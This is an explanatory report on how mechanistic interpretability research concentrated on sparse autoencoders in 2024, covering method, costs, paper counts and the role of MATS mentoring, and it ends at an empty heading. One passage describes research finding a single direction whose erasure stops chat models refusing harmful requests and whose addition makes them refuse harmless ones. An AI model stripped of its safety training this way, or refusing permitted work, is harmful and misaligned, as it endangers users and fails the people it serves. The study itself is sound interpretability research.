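# The concentration of mechanistic interpretability research on sparse autoencoders in 2024

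## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how large was the field that took it up?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computation. It is a small part of interpretability, the wider field of explaining models, much of which doesn't involve examining their internals. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express the internal numbers of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024 the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a large SAE project, and many smaller groups also worked on SAEs. Some researchers complained that one technique was taking up too much of a small field's effort. Assessing that complaint requires knowing why researchers wanted SAEs, what resources SAEs required, and how few people there were to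 work on them.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, then recomputes that list at each layer. The list at any point is called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, most activations that researchers study have 512 numbers. Some layers consist of neurons, units that each output a single number. The obvious way to interpret a network is to work out what each neuron detects.

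Attempts to interpret individual neurons went badly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that one fired is not enough to tell which kind of input it was responding to.

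The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and still work despite some interference, provided that few concepts are present at once. Anthropic's researchers had produced superposition in a toy network that had to store 400 concepts with 30 neurons. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the network gave one neuron each to 30 concepts and failed on the rest when every concept mattered all the time, but superposition appeared when the concepts were rare.

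Researchers have since challenged the hypothesis, including one who helped to establish it. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, found the first published example of superposition with Chris Olah in 2019. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it, and estimated that in one modern language model about 90% of neuron poles (positive and negative firing, taken separately) have one main job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of units as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One of their neurons pushes the model towards the word "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking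 program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that make it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The argument continues. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. People choosing a method in 2023 had other evidence. By Cammarata's account, the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. If neurons were that hard to interpret, it made sense to look for the hidden directions instead.

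### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and first passes it through an encoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

W_e is a grid of learned weights with one row per dictionary entry, b_e is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output has M numbers, with M usually far larger than n. Each of these M entries is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

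x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus an offset. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to lower a loss, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's activation, and λ sets its weight. The version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also multiplies each f_i by the length of its direction. Without this or a similar constraint, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking their values and lengthening their directions.

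A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary holds three directions of length one: d1 = (1, 0) for dogs, d2 = (−0.6, 0.8) for legal language and d3 = (−0.6, −0.8) for French. The encoder's rows are the same three directions, the offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose the model reads a contract and its activation is x = (−1.2, 1.6). The first number depends on all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, leaving f = (0, 2, 0), which represents legal language at strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which equals x, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

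Other codes, such as f = (1.2, 3, 1), also rebuild x with zero error, but this one represents all three concepts as present in a text about only one of them. Its latents sum to 5.2, so its loss is 0.52, and training moves away from it. The penalty also causes training to pull the latents' values below their true size, because a strength of 1.95 instead of 2 gives a slightly lower loss (0.1975).

Interference occurs when two concepts are active at once. Dogs and legal language, each at strength 1, add up to x = (0.4, 0.8), which the encoder maps to f = (0.4, 0.4, 0). The right two latents are active, but at less than half their correct strength, and the squared reconstruction error is 0.288. Like superposition, an SAE therefore depends on few concepts being active at a time.

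An SAE is trained without labels for concepts, and a latent may or may not match a concept that a human would recognise. Many papers call latents "features", a word they also use for the concepts in the model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses "latent" to distinguish the two.

SAEs belong to dictionary learning, a family of methods that neuroscientists applied to the visual cortex in the 1990s. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, describes early SAEs that learned to detect edges in images. The family also includes later variants such as transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation, and crosscoders, which read from several layers or models together. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition, but found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They also tried several classic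 dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE, mainly because it could handle very large datasets.

In 2024 the other two laboratories changed how an SAE enforces sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept only the k most active latents and set the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary and removes the shrinkage it causes. Lieberum and colleagues set a latent to zero below a learned threshold, and penalised the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations.

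### What researchers wanted SAEs for

One use of sparse autoencoders is to name what a model represents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues automated this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active and asked it to describe the latent. A second model then used only that description to predict how active the latent would be on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, latents scored higher than neurons and older decompositions, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied between latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary.

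A second use is steering, in which a researcher raises or lowers a latent by hand and lets the model continue. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and reported that such latents could cause behaviour as well as respond to text. In a preliminary test on a four-layer model, Anthropic had switched latents off or doubled them and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of the same size. Changing the latents generally had more effect, which is some evidence that their directions play a role in the model's computation and do not merely look meaningful to people.

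SAEs can also help trace circuits, the chains of components that produce a behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues took a latent that predicts a closing parenthesis, switched off latents in the previous layer one at a time, and ranked them by how much the first latent's activation fell. They repeated this backwards through the layers to build a tree of causes.

All of this depends on how accurate the SAE's reconstruction is, and the reconstruction loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Gao and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with a far larger SAE, and GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

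### The cost, compared with a linear probe

A linear probe, a classifier that detects one chosen property, is a simpler alternative for many purposes. To test whether a model's activations indicate that a text is in French, a researcher collects French and non-French examples, records the activations x for each, and fits the formula p = σ(w·x + b), where w is a list of n weights, b is a single offset, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the probe is simple and well understood, it is a natural baseline for judging SAEs on the same task. Gao and colleagues also used probes to evaluate their SAEs, fitting them to one latent at a time on 61 yes-or-no tasks to see whether the SAEs had learned concepts they expected to find.

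*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a probe needs labelled examples, while an SAE needs no labels but does need a trained dictionary. A probe can therefore find only what somebody thought to label.

An SAE takes more computing power to train than a probe because it has many more weights. A probe has about n weights, while an SAE with M latents and separate encoder and decoder weights has about 2 × M × n. An SAE with 131,072 latents therefore has as many weights as some 262,000 probes. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of this size in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the 8 billion activations in a full training run take about 24 hours. Their whole project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and filled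 about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of disk.

Cunningham and colleagues could train a small SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor. A student could therefore take up the technique on a small model at almost no cost, but training SAEs on every layer of a modern model took the resources of a large company.

### From small models to commercial ones

The main releases of 2023 and 2024 took eleven months from first to last.

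| Published | Work | Model studied | Dictionaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | About 1,000 latents in the main comparison |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues (Anthropic) | A one-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 latents; close study of one with 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic) | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents |
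| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Up to 16 million latents |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2, in three sizes | Over 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total |

The two 2023 papers came from separate groups. Bricken and colleagues credit others with investigating SAEs independently, in response to Anthropic's toy-network paper. Both papers studied models far too small for practical use, and it was not yet known whether the method would work on a large one.

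In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, out of as many as 34 million, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active over 10 million tokens. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues cut the dead share to 7% in their own largest SAE.

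Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were proprietary, which made it hard for outsiders to build on either result. Google DeepMind's release was meant to fix that. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry, and they made theirs freely available. Gemma Scope 2, its 2025 successor, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

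Throughout this growth, researchers had no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one, as Lieberum and colleagues noted. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used the training loss as a proxy, but had "little confidence" that it was the best one.

### About fifty positions

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 50" full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. By that estimate, about a third of them (17) were on its own team, which had hired ten people the year before.

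The number is rough. It comes from a recruitment notice that gives no list or method, and a count of full-time positions probably misses most students and people on short fellowships. If the true total was 75, Anthropic's share was 23%, which is still large for one team.

In a field with 50 full-time positions, each person who changes topic shifts 2% of the workforce. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling up SAEs was "a major priority" for Anthropic's team after October 2023. The team also had groups working on circuits and on attention (the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens). But if only half of its 17 members worked on SAEs, this one team's decision would have committed about a sixth of the field's full-time positions to them.

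Decisions like this also affect researchers outside the laboratories. Once a laboratory has paid for a set of SAEs and released it, an outsider can start an SAE project immediately, and a method without a similar release looks more expensive. Researchers also moved between the groups. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper, did that work with the research group EleutherAI and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about ten weeks. By May 2024, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

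## How much of the field's work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders?

About a fifth of the field's work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), going by the most repeatable count available. One researcher picked out 89 interpretability papers from the submissions to a large machine-learning conference in autumn 2024, and 18 of them were on SAEs. This count uses a fairly broad definition of the field and measures only papers. The share of people or money may have been quite different, and evidence on both is poor. Insiders thought the share was large. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called SAEs "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work" in the abstract of a late 2024 talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), but gave no figure.

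### Papers, people, money and computing power

Concentration is the share of a field's people, papers, money or computing power that goes to one approach. These four shares can differ widely in the same year.

Papers are the easiest to count, because anyone can read the titles and abstracts. But a count gives every paper the same weight. The *Sparse Coding* entry in the shallow review, a yearly survey of AI safety research, lists work on SAEs and related methods, including a paper with 27 authors, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, and another with one. Papers also appear months after the work behind them, and some work never becomes a paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists. Researchers also posted results on the forum LessWrong, which had a tag for SAEs by April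 2024, according to its *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page.

Critics were worried about where a small field's effort was going, and a count of people would measure that more closely. But it would require deciding how to count a researcher who trains an SAE one month and fits a probe the next, or a student who works on interpretability two days a week.

The share of funding that went to sparse autoencoders is even harder to measure. Much of the field's money pays for salaries and computers inside companies, which rarely break down their research budgets by technique. Grants are often public, but a grant to a person or an organisation may not specify a method.

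Measuring the field's work by computing power would make SAEs look dominant even if most researchers worked on other methods, because training a large set of SAEs, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, takes far more computing power than training linear probes. If one team trained Gemma Scope and every other researcher fitted probes, nearly all the field's computing power would still go to SAEs.

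### The 2024 workshop

The obvious place to count papers is the mechanistic interpretability workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Its organisers accepted 93 papers (ICML, 2024). A simple rule would be to count a paper if its title or abstract is about sparse autoencoders or another form of dictionary learning, but not if it only cites such work.

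At least four of the 93 pass:

- Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and used them to study every attention head in GPT-2 Small.
- Karvonen et al. (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested SAEs on models of chess and Othello, where researchers know in advance some of the concepts a good SAE should find.
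- Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, compared several kinds of SAE as tools for editing a model's behaviour.
- Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to an older image model and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

At least four of the 93 papers on the list (4%) were on sparse autoencoders. The true share could be several times higher, but finding it would require applying the rule to every other abstract on the list.

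The organisers clearly wanted SAE papers. One of the six topics in their call was decoding superposition, with SAEs as the example, and elsewhere they wrote that they were "particularly excited" about work building on dictionary learning. This probably raised the share of SAE papers. The prizes don't show the same preference. Karvonen and colleagues received an honourable mention, but the three cash prizes went to other kinds of work. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024), which won the first prize, studied how a model arranges related concepts, such as "dog" and "mammal", in its activation space. Five prize papers are too few to estimate a share from, and the judges picked them for quality.

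Timing matters more, because submissions closed on 29 May 2024, in the same month that Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and before OpenAI and Google DeepMind released theirs. Even a complete count would therefore mostly reflect projects that began before these large releases, and would miss any increase in SAE work that followed.

The ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability has no 2023 edition to compare it with. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced it as the first academic workshop on the subject. The second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

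### A count from autumn 2024

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) provides a better-timed sample, because it took submissions for its 2025 meeting in autumn 2024. Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher, skimmed about 4,000 of the submitted titles and listed the ones she found interesting in a public spreadsheet, with comments.

This count covers the first 97 papers on that list (rows 4 to 100), all within the first 120 or so rows, which Rigg described as better than the rest. Eight are labelled "not interp". Of the other 89, 18 (20%) have sparse autoencoders, SAEs or dictionary learning in their titles.

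This figure may be too high because Rigg found papers by searching for keywords, two of which were "sparse" and "sae". Of the 89 titles, 34 contain at least one of the other search terms, such as "mechanistic", "interpretable" or "feature", and six of those 34 (18%) name SAEs. So the keywords don't seem to have distorted the result much, though this is a weak check with so few papers.

The title rule also misses some SAE papers. One is *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*; the shallow review lists a paper with almost the same title under sparse coding. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* is borderline, since Rigg describes it as finding a logical operation that acts on SAE features. Five more papers of this kind would bring the share to 26%, so a fair estimate for this list seems to be between 18% and 26%.

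The list is still one person's selection. Rigg included papers on biological neurons and heart data, and left out whatever didn't look interesting. But it includes submissions that the conference later rejected, so it shows what people were working on better than a list of accepted papers would.

Combining venues would give a bigger sample but count some papers twice. Rigg marked five of the 18 SAE papers as reposts of earlier work. One of them, by Kissane and colleagues, had already appeared at the ICML workshop. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde et al., 2024), another SAE paper, was presented at two NeurIPS workshops that year.

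Yearly counts of the phrase "sparse autoencoder" on arXiv, the preprint server, would not show what share of the field's work was on SAEs either. The phrase is older than the use of SAEs on language models, so a raw count would include unrelated work. A rising count would show that SAE work grew, but not that its share of the field did, since the rest of the field may have been growing too. A table in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 variants on the basic SAE and credits 11 of them to work dated 2024. Many people were evidently trying to improve SAEs that year, but the table doesn't show what fraction of the field they were.

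### The effective number of approaches

A single share leaves out how the rest of the field was divided. If SAEs had 20% and one other method had 80%, the field would be very concentrated, just not on SAEs. Economists and ecologists have a standard way to summarise all the shares at once, which here gives an effective number of approaches:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²)

Each s is one approach's share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. Four approaches with a quarter each give N = 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one approach has 70% and three others have 10% each, N = 1 / (0.49 + 3 × 0.01) = 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal approaches. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so a few very small approaches barely change N.

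To use the formula, someone has to sort the papers into approaches. The titles of the 89 ICLR submissions allow a crude version of this. (Heads are the units of a model's attention mechanism.)

| What the title names | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders or dictionary learning | 18 | 20% |
| Circuits or heads | 13 | 15% |
| Neurons | 6 | 7% |
| None of these | 52 | 58% |

N depends heavily on how the 52 papers in the last row are grouped. It is 2.5 if they all count as one approach and 13.6 if each counts as its own. Both groupings are unrealistic, the first because the papers include work on chess-playing networks, on political views in language models and on translating activations into plain text, and the second because many of the papers share methods. If they fell into five groups of about equal size, N would be 7.4.

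For comparison, if 80% of a field's papers were on one approach, its effective number could not exceed 1.6, however varied the rest were. The ICLR list shows no such concentration. SAEs were the largest group whose titles name a method, but the list also included much other work. Four confirmed cases are not enough to apply the formula to the 93 workshop papers, because N depends on how all the others divide up.

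### Estimates of people and money

The *Sparse Coding* entry estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on the topic (two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent). This estimate can't be combined with Anthropic's April 2024 estimate of about 50 full-time positions in all of mechanistic interpretability to calculate the topic's share of the field, because the result would be between 100% and 200%.

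The two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of the field's work that was on SAEs in 2024. The papers in the entry date mostly from 2025, by which time the field had grown. The entry also counts full-time equivalents, while Anthropic counted full-time positions. The entry gives no method for its estimate, and the top of its range is twice the bottom. It is still reasonable evidence that dozens of people were working on SAEs by 2025. It has no figure for money.

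The entry's list of 43 papers is more informative than the headcount. Nanda is an author of 12 and Nora Belrose of another five, so one or the other worked on 17 of the papers, or 40%. If 2024 was similar, a paper count would overstate how many people independently decided that SAEs were worth their time, since a junior researcher often works on whatever the senior author has chosen.

A usable estimate of the share of researchers' time spent on sparse autoencoders in 2024 would require a list of everyone in the field and roughly how each person divided their time between methods. Estimating the share of spending would also require their salaries and the cost of computing. Laboratories could compile these records for their own staff. Without them, any precise figure for either share is a guess.

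### A share of which field?

Even with those records, the answer would depend on what counts as the field. SAE work is a smaller share of all interpretability research than of mechanistic interpretability research, and its share may also differ among researchers whose main concern is AI safety.

The line between interpretability and mechanistic interpretability isn't always clear, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* distinguishes mechanistic interpretability mainly by its ambition to reverse-engineer a network completely and its strong motivation towards AI safety. Some researchers prefer a stricter, technical definition, which requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from a model's input to its output. That definition would exclude most of the field's early work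 and presumably also SAE papers that only name what a model represents, so it would reduce both the number of SAE papers and the total number of papers in the field.

Social boundaries also make it harder to estimate how much of the field's work was on SAEs. The organisers of the ICML workshop described "relatively disparate circles" in industry and academia, each with its own notation and terminology. University researchers who study language processing had been holding their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, for years. The first paper in the 2024 volume, *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Kim and colleagues, 2024), is about editing texts to explain a model's decisions, which doesn't require an SAE. A regional meeting in New England in August 2024 had morning talks on how different models come to represent the world alike, software for inspecting models, and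 models that drift away from their instructions, according to NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) page. None of the morning's talk titles mentions SAEs, even though the meeting had "mechanistic interpretability" in its name.

Sparse autoencoders had reached language-processing researchers by 2025. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists a sparse autoencoder benchmark among the 28 full papers at that year's workshop, but one paper isn't enough to tell how fast the method spread.

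The ICLR list shows how far the choice of denominator can move the result:

| Denominator | All papers | SAE papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every paper in the first 97 | 97 | 18 | 19% |
| Without those labelled "not interp" | 89 | 18 | 20% |
| Only those to which Rigg gave a score for interest | 36 | 9 | 25% |
| Only titles that name SAEs, circuits, heads or neurons | 37 | 18 | 49% |

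The last row is too narrow to represent mechanistic interpretability fairly. It drops papers such as *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, on how language models do sums, because the title doesn't name a component. But it shows how two people could look at the same papers and disagree about whether SAEs made up a fifth of the field or half of it. The share depends on whether the field includes all research on what goes on inside models or only the study of circuits, neurons and latents.

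Most of the complaints concern the safety-motivated part of the field, which is the hardest part to measure because titles rarely reveal motives. Four of the 18 SAE papers apply SAEs to microscope images, radiology reports, mental health or image generation, and have little to do with safety. Counting only safety research would remove them from the numerator, but it would also remove many of the non-SAE papers from the denominator.

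Two facts suggest that the share was higher among safety researchers than in the list as a whole. Anthropic's team, a large part of this small field, had made SAEs a major priority. Also, four of the five papers that Rigg's comments label as work from the MATS training programme are about SAEs.

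## How did training programmes lead new researchers to sparse autoencoders?

The best-documented route was the mentoring programme MATS. Applicants competed for places under particular mentors, so the choice of mentors largely determined what the scholars would work on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind led one of the largest groups, which taught candidates about SAEs before choosing whom to admit. Nanda co-wrote eight of the research papers that MATS lists for its two 2024 cohorts, and seven of those eight are on SAEs or a close variant. It is less clear how much of this interest the programme created and how much applicants already had.

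### How MATS fills its places

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues call their approach "mentor-centric" in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Would-be mentors submit an expression of interest, and the programme's leaders choose among them. They ask how much a mentor's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it might open a new direction if the field needed one. They also consider the mentor's experience, what the mentor would do without MATS, and how the choice would affect the wider field.

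Next, MATS decides how many scholars each mentor gets. In Winter 2023-24 it was short of money and couldn't give mentors all the scholars they wanted, so it allotted places according to how valuable one more scholar would be to each mentor. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. The total number of places also depended partly on who the mentors were, because funders gave more when they were enthusiastic about the mentors.

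According to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, candidates applied to work under a particular mentor, who reviewed their applications. They mostly had to answer that mentor's questions and show relevant research experience. Nanda, one of the mentors, asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Everyone who applied to work with him had therefore done some work in the subject before the programme began.

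Mentors differed in how much they decided after that. Most commonly, they shaped a project that the scholar had helped choose, but some assigned topics or offered a list. In the Summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter were assigned a project or chose one from a list. Scholars' choices mostly stayed within their mentor's subject, so a scholar who joined an interpretability stream was unlikely to spend the ten weeks on something else.

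### Interpretability in the winter cohort

MATS received 429 applications for Winter 2023-24 and took 63 scholars. In the comments on the programme's retrospective, co-author Ryan Kidd put interpretability at 44% of the cohort's research, which would be about 28 people. Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the two-day final symposium and took up all of the first day. Mechanistic interpretability, the narrower category, featured in 37% of the talks.

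In the previous cohort, Summer 2023, about a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations (tests of what models can or will do) and demonstrations. The comparable winter figure for mechanistic interpretability is 37%, since the 44% and 52% figures cover all interpretability. The 37% counts talks rather than projects, but the increase is large enough that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

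If 37% of the winter scholars worked on mechanistic interpretability, that was about 23 people, at a time when Anthropic estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. But the scholars worked for only ten weeks, so the 23 would have done about four and a half years' work between them, or 9% of what 50 full-time researchers do in a year. Their later careers could matter more. If half of the 23 stayed in the subject, one cohort would add 11 or 12 people to it, and MATS ran two cohorts a year.

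Rocket and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors with one style of research "might unintentionally steer" the composition of the technical AI safety field. They compared one cohort of roughly 60 scholars in the programme with a field of about 500 researchers, which makes the cohort equal to about 12% of the field.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda had ten scholars in the winter cohort, while the average mentor had about three. His scholars made up 16% of the cohort and, if Kidd is right that 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, more than a third of its interpretability researchers.

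Unlike the other mentors that winter, Nanda chose scholars through a training course. It ran online from 20 November to 22 December 2023, starting the month after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Thirty people entered the course, and ten went on to the research phase in Berkeley. Another 14 audited it, knowing they couldn't continue.

In the first three weeks, Nanda did research live in front of the trainees, brainstormed open problems with them and lectured on SAEs and the field's other core techniques. Reading groups covered four papers: *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition in toy networks, and two papers on circuits. Trainees also had a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. These weeks were a general introduction to the field in which SAEs had a prominent place.

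The course ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda decided whom to admit mainly on the results. The successful pairs then continued their sprint projects in Berkeley. A pair could therefore work until the middle of March on a topic they had picked in December, a few weeks after their first lectures. Many scholars also applied for an extension from April to July, and MATS accepted 72% of applicants. Some scholars may have spent half a year on a topic they chose for the two-week sprint.

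Other teaching material made SAEs easier to start on. Callum McDougall wrote SAE exercises for the third edition of ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research. McDougall explains in *sae-exercises-mats* that releasing the exercises separately from the rest of the course seemed useful after conversations with Nanda and others in the interpretability streams at MATS. This shows that ARENA taught SAEs, but not how much teaching time they took up or how many students went on to work on them.

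Open-source SAEs also helped. Nanda, commenting on a proposal involving them on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, said he expected good ones to benefit MATS scholars and the rest of the field.

### What the stream's scholars worked on

MATS publishes a list of papers for each cohort. The table shows those with Nanda as an author from the Winter 2023-24 cohort (covered in MATS's *Winter 2024*) and the Summer 2024 cohort. It leaves out *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field with 29 authors.

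| Cohort | What the project did | SAEs or a variant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023-24 | Traced circuits with transcoders | Yes |
| Winter 2023-24 | Trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Designed BatchTopK, an SAE that uses more latents on some tokens than on others | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Built tests of whether SAEs can separate and remove chosen concepts | Yes |
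| Summer 2024 | Found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request | No |
| Summer 2024 | Found latents that track whether a model recognises a person or film | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Used SAEs to study how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Tested whether SAEs find a complete set of indivisible concepts | Yes |

Two more SAE papers on the summer list, one about removing knowledge from a model and one about steering, have Nanda's DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy as an author. Conmy was also a MATS mentor that summer. Including these two papers brings the count to nine out of ten.

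Authorship is only a rough guide to who was in which stream, and the lists leave out projects that never became papers. The two winter papers list five scholars between them, while the stream had ten places. The unlisted projects may have been more varied, but even if Nanda's scholars had done eight unlisted projects, none involving SAEs, SAEs would still have accounted for seven of 16 projects, far above the roughly 20% in the best count of the field's papers.

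The project that didn't use SAEs had the widest influence. It found a single direction in each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. Erasing the direction stops the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. MATS lists 389 citations for this paper, compared with 346 for the 11 SAE papers on the same list combined. Citations don't measure quality, and this paper also offered a way to disable a model's safety training, which interests many people outside interpretability. Still, the project shows that a scholar in a stream dominated by SAEs could do well with a simpler method.

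### SAE papers across three cohorts

MATS streams other than Nanda's also produced SAE papers. The full lists, sorted here by title and abstract, show how quickly the subject grew across the programme.

| Cohort | Scholars | Papers listed | On interpretability | On SAEs or variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 35 | 17 | 11 |

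Interpretability made up half or nearly half of the papers in all three cohorts, if the two papers on steering in the first row count as interpretability. But the share of interpretability papers that were on SAEs rose from zero to a third, and then to almost two thirds.

The lists have flaws. The summer list includes a paper on AI blackmail that appeared in 2025, so MATS evidently credits cohorts with some of their members' later work. The September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, also from MATS, is missing from the *Winter 2023* list, which covers the first of the three cohorts. That cohort's row has only eight papers, so its zero is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the two 2024 cohorts is better evidence, though it too depends on a few dozen papers.

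By the summer, SAEs had spread well beyond one stream. Four of that summer's 11 papers have neither Nanda nor Conmy as an author. Lee Sharkey, another mentor, co-wrote one of them, which treats an SAE as a way of compressing an explanation. Kola Ayonrinde, a scholar, wrote one alone. Scholars wrote the other two with university researchers, one on SAEs for board-game models and one on an SAE design that takes less compute to train.

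Seven of these 11 papers proposed new SAE designs, built tests or examined what SAEs find. The other four mainly used SAEs to learn something about a language model or to change its behaviour. This split is unsurprising for short projects by newcomers. Researchers can compare a new SAE design with existing ones on standard measures within weeks, but it is much harder to know in advance whether ten weeks of studying a model will produce anything worth reporting.

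### The plan to reduce interpretability's share

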